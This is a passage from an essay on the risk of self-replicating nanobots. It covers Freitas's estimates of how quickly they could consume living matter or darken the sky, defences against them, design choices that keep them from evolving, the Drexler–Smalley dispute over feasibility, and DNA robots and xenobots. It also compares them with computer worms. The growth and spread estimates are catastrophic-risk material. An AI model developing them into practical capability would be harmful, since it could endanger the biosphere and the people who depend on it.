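Nanobots could also run short of materials. Existing designs contain up to 8 percent sulphur by weight, but living things contain only about 0.2 percent. A nanobot might have to process about 40 times its own weight to get enough sulphur, which would raise the doubling time from 100 seconds to more than an hour. The first 92 doublings would then take over four days. Designers could reduce this delay by using less sulphur.

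Ordinary rock contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron but hardly any usable energy, so nanobots made from rock would have to run on sunlight. Freitas estimates that they would need at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things, even if they covered every continent.

Nanobots that spread from one place soon stop growing exponentially, because those in the middle have only other nanobots around them and only those at the edge can still feed. Growth then depends on how fast the edge moves. At a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to reach the whole planet. Many separate releases would shorten this time.

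Nanobots that replicated slowly might give off too little heat to be detected, but plants would partly grow back as the nanobots consumed them. Freitas estimates that nanobots would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter every year to outpace regrowth.

His most worrying case is gray dust, airborne nanobots that take carbon from the air and run on sunlight. They would multiply exponentially until they began to shade each other. By his calculation, they could block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days, when instruments would detect the dimming, and nearly all of it 3.5 hours later. Better dust monitors could detect the nanobots earlier. But Conficker's defenders took 74 days to agree to block a list of domain names, so 3.5 hours would be enough only if the countermeasure were already in place.

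Freitas proposes a defensive fleet of robots that cannot replicate. If about 88 kilograms of them were released from each of a million sites, they would sweep the air with fine nets in a day. Like most of his defences, this requires technology as advanced as the attackers'. His conclusion that defenders could detect every scenario early enough therefore depends on their having spent years preparing.

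Joy objected to an earlier defence of this kind, Drexler's proposed "immune system" for the biosphere, because it could malfunction and attack the biosphere. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) responds that giving up the technology would be more dangerous, because bans would fail and would mostly stop responsible groups from developing defences. This is persuasive if attackers can work in secret with modest equipment, but a ban would be easier to enforce if building a dangerous nanobot took thousands of specialists and unusual factories.

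### Why a nanobot would probably not evolve

A population of nanobots could do all this damage without changing. It would need heritable variation to keep getting past new defences as bacteria do, and several features of a designed machine would hinder that.

Small changes to a self-replicating nanobot's parts would probably stop it from working. Proteins are flexible, and many still work when a mutation replaces one of their building blocks. A nanobot made of rigid parts is more like a gearbox, in which one part of the wrong shape jams the rest. Compiled programs have a similar weakness. But nobody knows what share of changes a nanobot would tolerate, because nobody has built one.

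Brittleness would not be enough to prevent working mutants in a population this large. Freitas's calculation gives a maximum of about 7 × 10³² nanobots. If one copy in ten had an error in its instructions, and only one such error in 10²⁰ left a nanobot that could reproduce, there would still be about 700 billion working mutants.

Designers could prevent nanobots from evolving by having each one check its instructions before using them. A 128-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ cases. If one copy in ten had errors, the chance that even one damaged set of instructions would pass the check anywhere in the population would be about one in five million. A nanobot with a broken checker might still pass on damaged instructions, but its offspring would normally have working checkers and reject them. The rate of inherited errors would be so far below the error threshold that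 selection would have no variation to act on.

A safer design stores no instructions in the nanobot. In a "broadcast architecture", an outside computer sends every machine its instructions. Freitas and Merkle describe tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces. One arm assembles a second, the two assemble two more, and the number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. The instructions, power and ready-made parts all come from outside, so copying stops if the signal or the parts are cut off. Unlike a cell, which carries its instructions in DNA, or von Neumann's automaton, an arm has no description to pass on. Even if one arm worked unusually well, the next would come from the same broadcast instructions as all the others.

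Nanobots would also lack the means of producing variation that bacteria have evolved, such as taking up genes from neighbours, unless designers added something similar. But these are all design choices, and someone who wanted nanobots to evolve could make different ones. Freitas thinks nanobots able to eat living matter are highly unlikely to arise by accident, but he considers it possible that they could come from deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps ones that use evolution as a design method.

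### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Drexler originally presented self-replicating assemblers as a way to manufacture things cheaply. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturers don't need them. A desktop "nanofactory" could build products, including another nanofactory, from purified chemicals. Its machinery would be fixed in place, as in an ordinary factory, and could not use natural materials.

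The number of factories could still grow exponentially, but each new one would need an owner to supply it with chemicals and power, so a leaking nanofactory would not be able to consume a forest.

Drexler says in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an announcement of his paper with Phoenix, that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators, known as gray goo. Phoenix and Drexler argue in the paper that building one would be very difficult and that hardly anyone would have a reason to, but they recommend prohibiting them anyway. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He worried more about powerful weapons that do not replicate, because armies would want them and could control them.

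The lack of a practical motive for building self-replicating nanobots offers little reassurance, because people have released destructive worms out of curiosity or rivalry, and the student who released the Morris worm gained nothing from it. The difficulty of building a nanobot is a better protection. A worm's author needs a computer and some free time, while a nanobot's builder would have to fit a chemical plant, a power supply and a control system into something smaller than a bacterium. That protection would weaken if nanofactories became common and could build any design sent to them. Their makers would then have to restrict what the nanofactories could build, much as Phoenix and Drexler proposed.

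### The dispute over feasibility

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, thought Drexler's assemblers could not work. He raised two objections in 2001. An assembler that controlled each atom would need many fingers around the place where it was working, and they would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might bond to one and not come off.

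The two men exchanged letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley described. His machines would bring whole molecules together in chosen positions, and the atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) also do precise chemistry without fingers.

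Smalley accepted the comparison but used it against Drexler. He argued that known enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or anything else that water would spoil. A machine without water would need an unknown kind of chemistry. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices could replace water and random motion, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would be reliable enough to use.

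The disagreement is about how long that list of reactions is. A long list would let assemblers build almost anything, as Drexler hoped, but a replicator needs only enough reactions to build itself. Smalley's argument also doesn't rule out replicators that work in water, since bacteria already do. An artificial version would share the weaknesses of living things and would have to compete with bacteria that have been adapting for billions of years.

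Smalley showed that assemblers faced serious problems but not that they were impossible, and Drexler never demonstrated one. *The New Atlantis* (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That is true, but people who propose a machine normally have to show that it works. The US National Research Council concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient manufacturing with assemblers would be.

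British scientists were mostly sceptical. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many workshop participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for urgent research into a more immediate problem, the effects of tiny particles on health and the environment. Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution* reported that a member of the panel dismissed gray goo as "science fiction".

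### What exists by 2026

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler of the kind Drexler described, let alone a nanobot that builds copies of itself from natural materials. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that the word "nanotechnology" often referred to largely unrelated work on materials and very small devices.

Some machines made of DNA come closer. In *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (2023), Feng Zhou and colleagues describe a device about 100 nanometres across that can copy itself by gripping parts, folding them into position and joining them. But the researchers supply the DNA parts and drive each step by changing the temperature and shining ultraviolet light, so the device cannot replicate outside the laboratory.

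The best-known recent case of artificial replication involves xenobots, small clusters of living cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, that swim with tiny beating hairs. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues put a dozen clusters into a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog cells. The swimming clusters pushed loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over about five days into new clusters that swam and, given fresh cells, made piles of their own.

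Round clusters replicated for at most two generations before the offspring were too small to continue. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better shape in simulation. It found a C shape, which works like a snowplough. When the researchers cut clusters into this shape, replication lasted up to four generations.

These clusters count as replicators, but only for a few rounds. They do not make cells, so the researchers supply them, as they supply parts for the DNA robot. The offspring also inherit nothing from the cluster that assembled them. Their genes come from the loose cells, and a pile of cells rounds itself into a ball even if a C-shaped cluster made it. Selection therefore cannot build on a cluster's advantage, and the only evolution in the experiment took place in the computer.

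### Nanobots and worms compared

| | Worms | Nanobots that eat living matter |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Since the 1970s | None so far |
| Hosts | At most millions of machines in the outbreaks described here | About 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter |
| Time per copy | Seconds for Slammer, perhaps days with a language model | 100 seconds at best, by Freitas's estimate |
| Doublings before hosts run out | 16 for Slammer | About 109 |
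| Spread to another continent | Under a second | Days or weeks by wind |
| How a new version arises | Someone edits a file | Someone redesigns a physical machine |

Nanobots would have far more hosts than computer worms do, and defenders could do less to protect those hosts. Defenders can patch or reinstall a computer, but they have no equivalent way to protect a forest or restore an extinct species.

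If nanobots did pass on variation, their large numbers would help them adapt. An error that gets past a defence, but occurs only once in 10²⁰ copies, would practically never appear in a worm on a few million machines. In Freitas's scenario, a nanobot population makes that many copies by its 67th doubling, when it weighs only about 250 kilograms.

Computer worms are much easier to change than nanobots would be. A person or a language model can edit a worm's code, test it and release it within minutes. A nanobot that needed a new tool to get past a defence would have to design a part that fits the rest of its machinery, then build and test it, with far less computing power than a television box. Its control software would be easier to alter, particularly if it accepted updates from outside. Nanobots that accepted such updates could acquire new behaviour as quickly as worms do, but only behaviour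 that their bodies could carry out.
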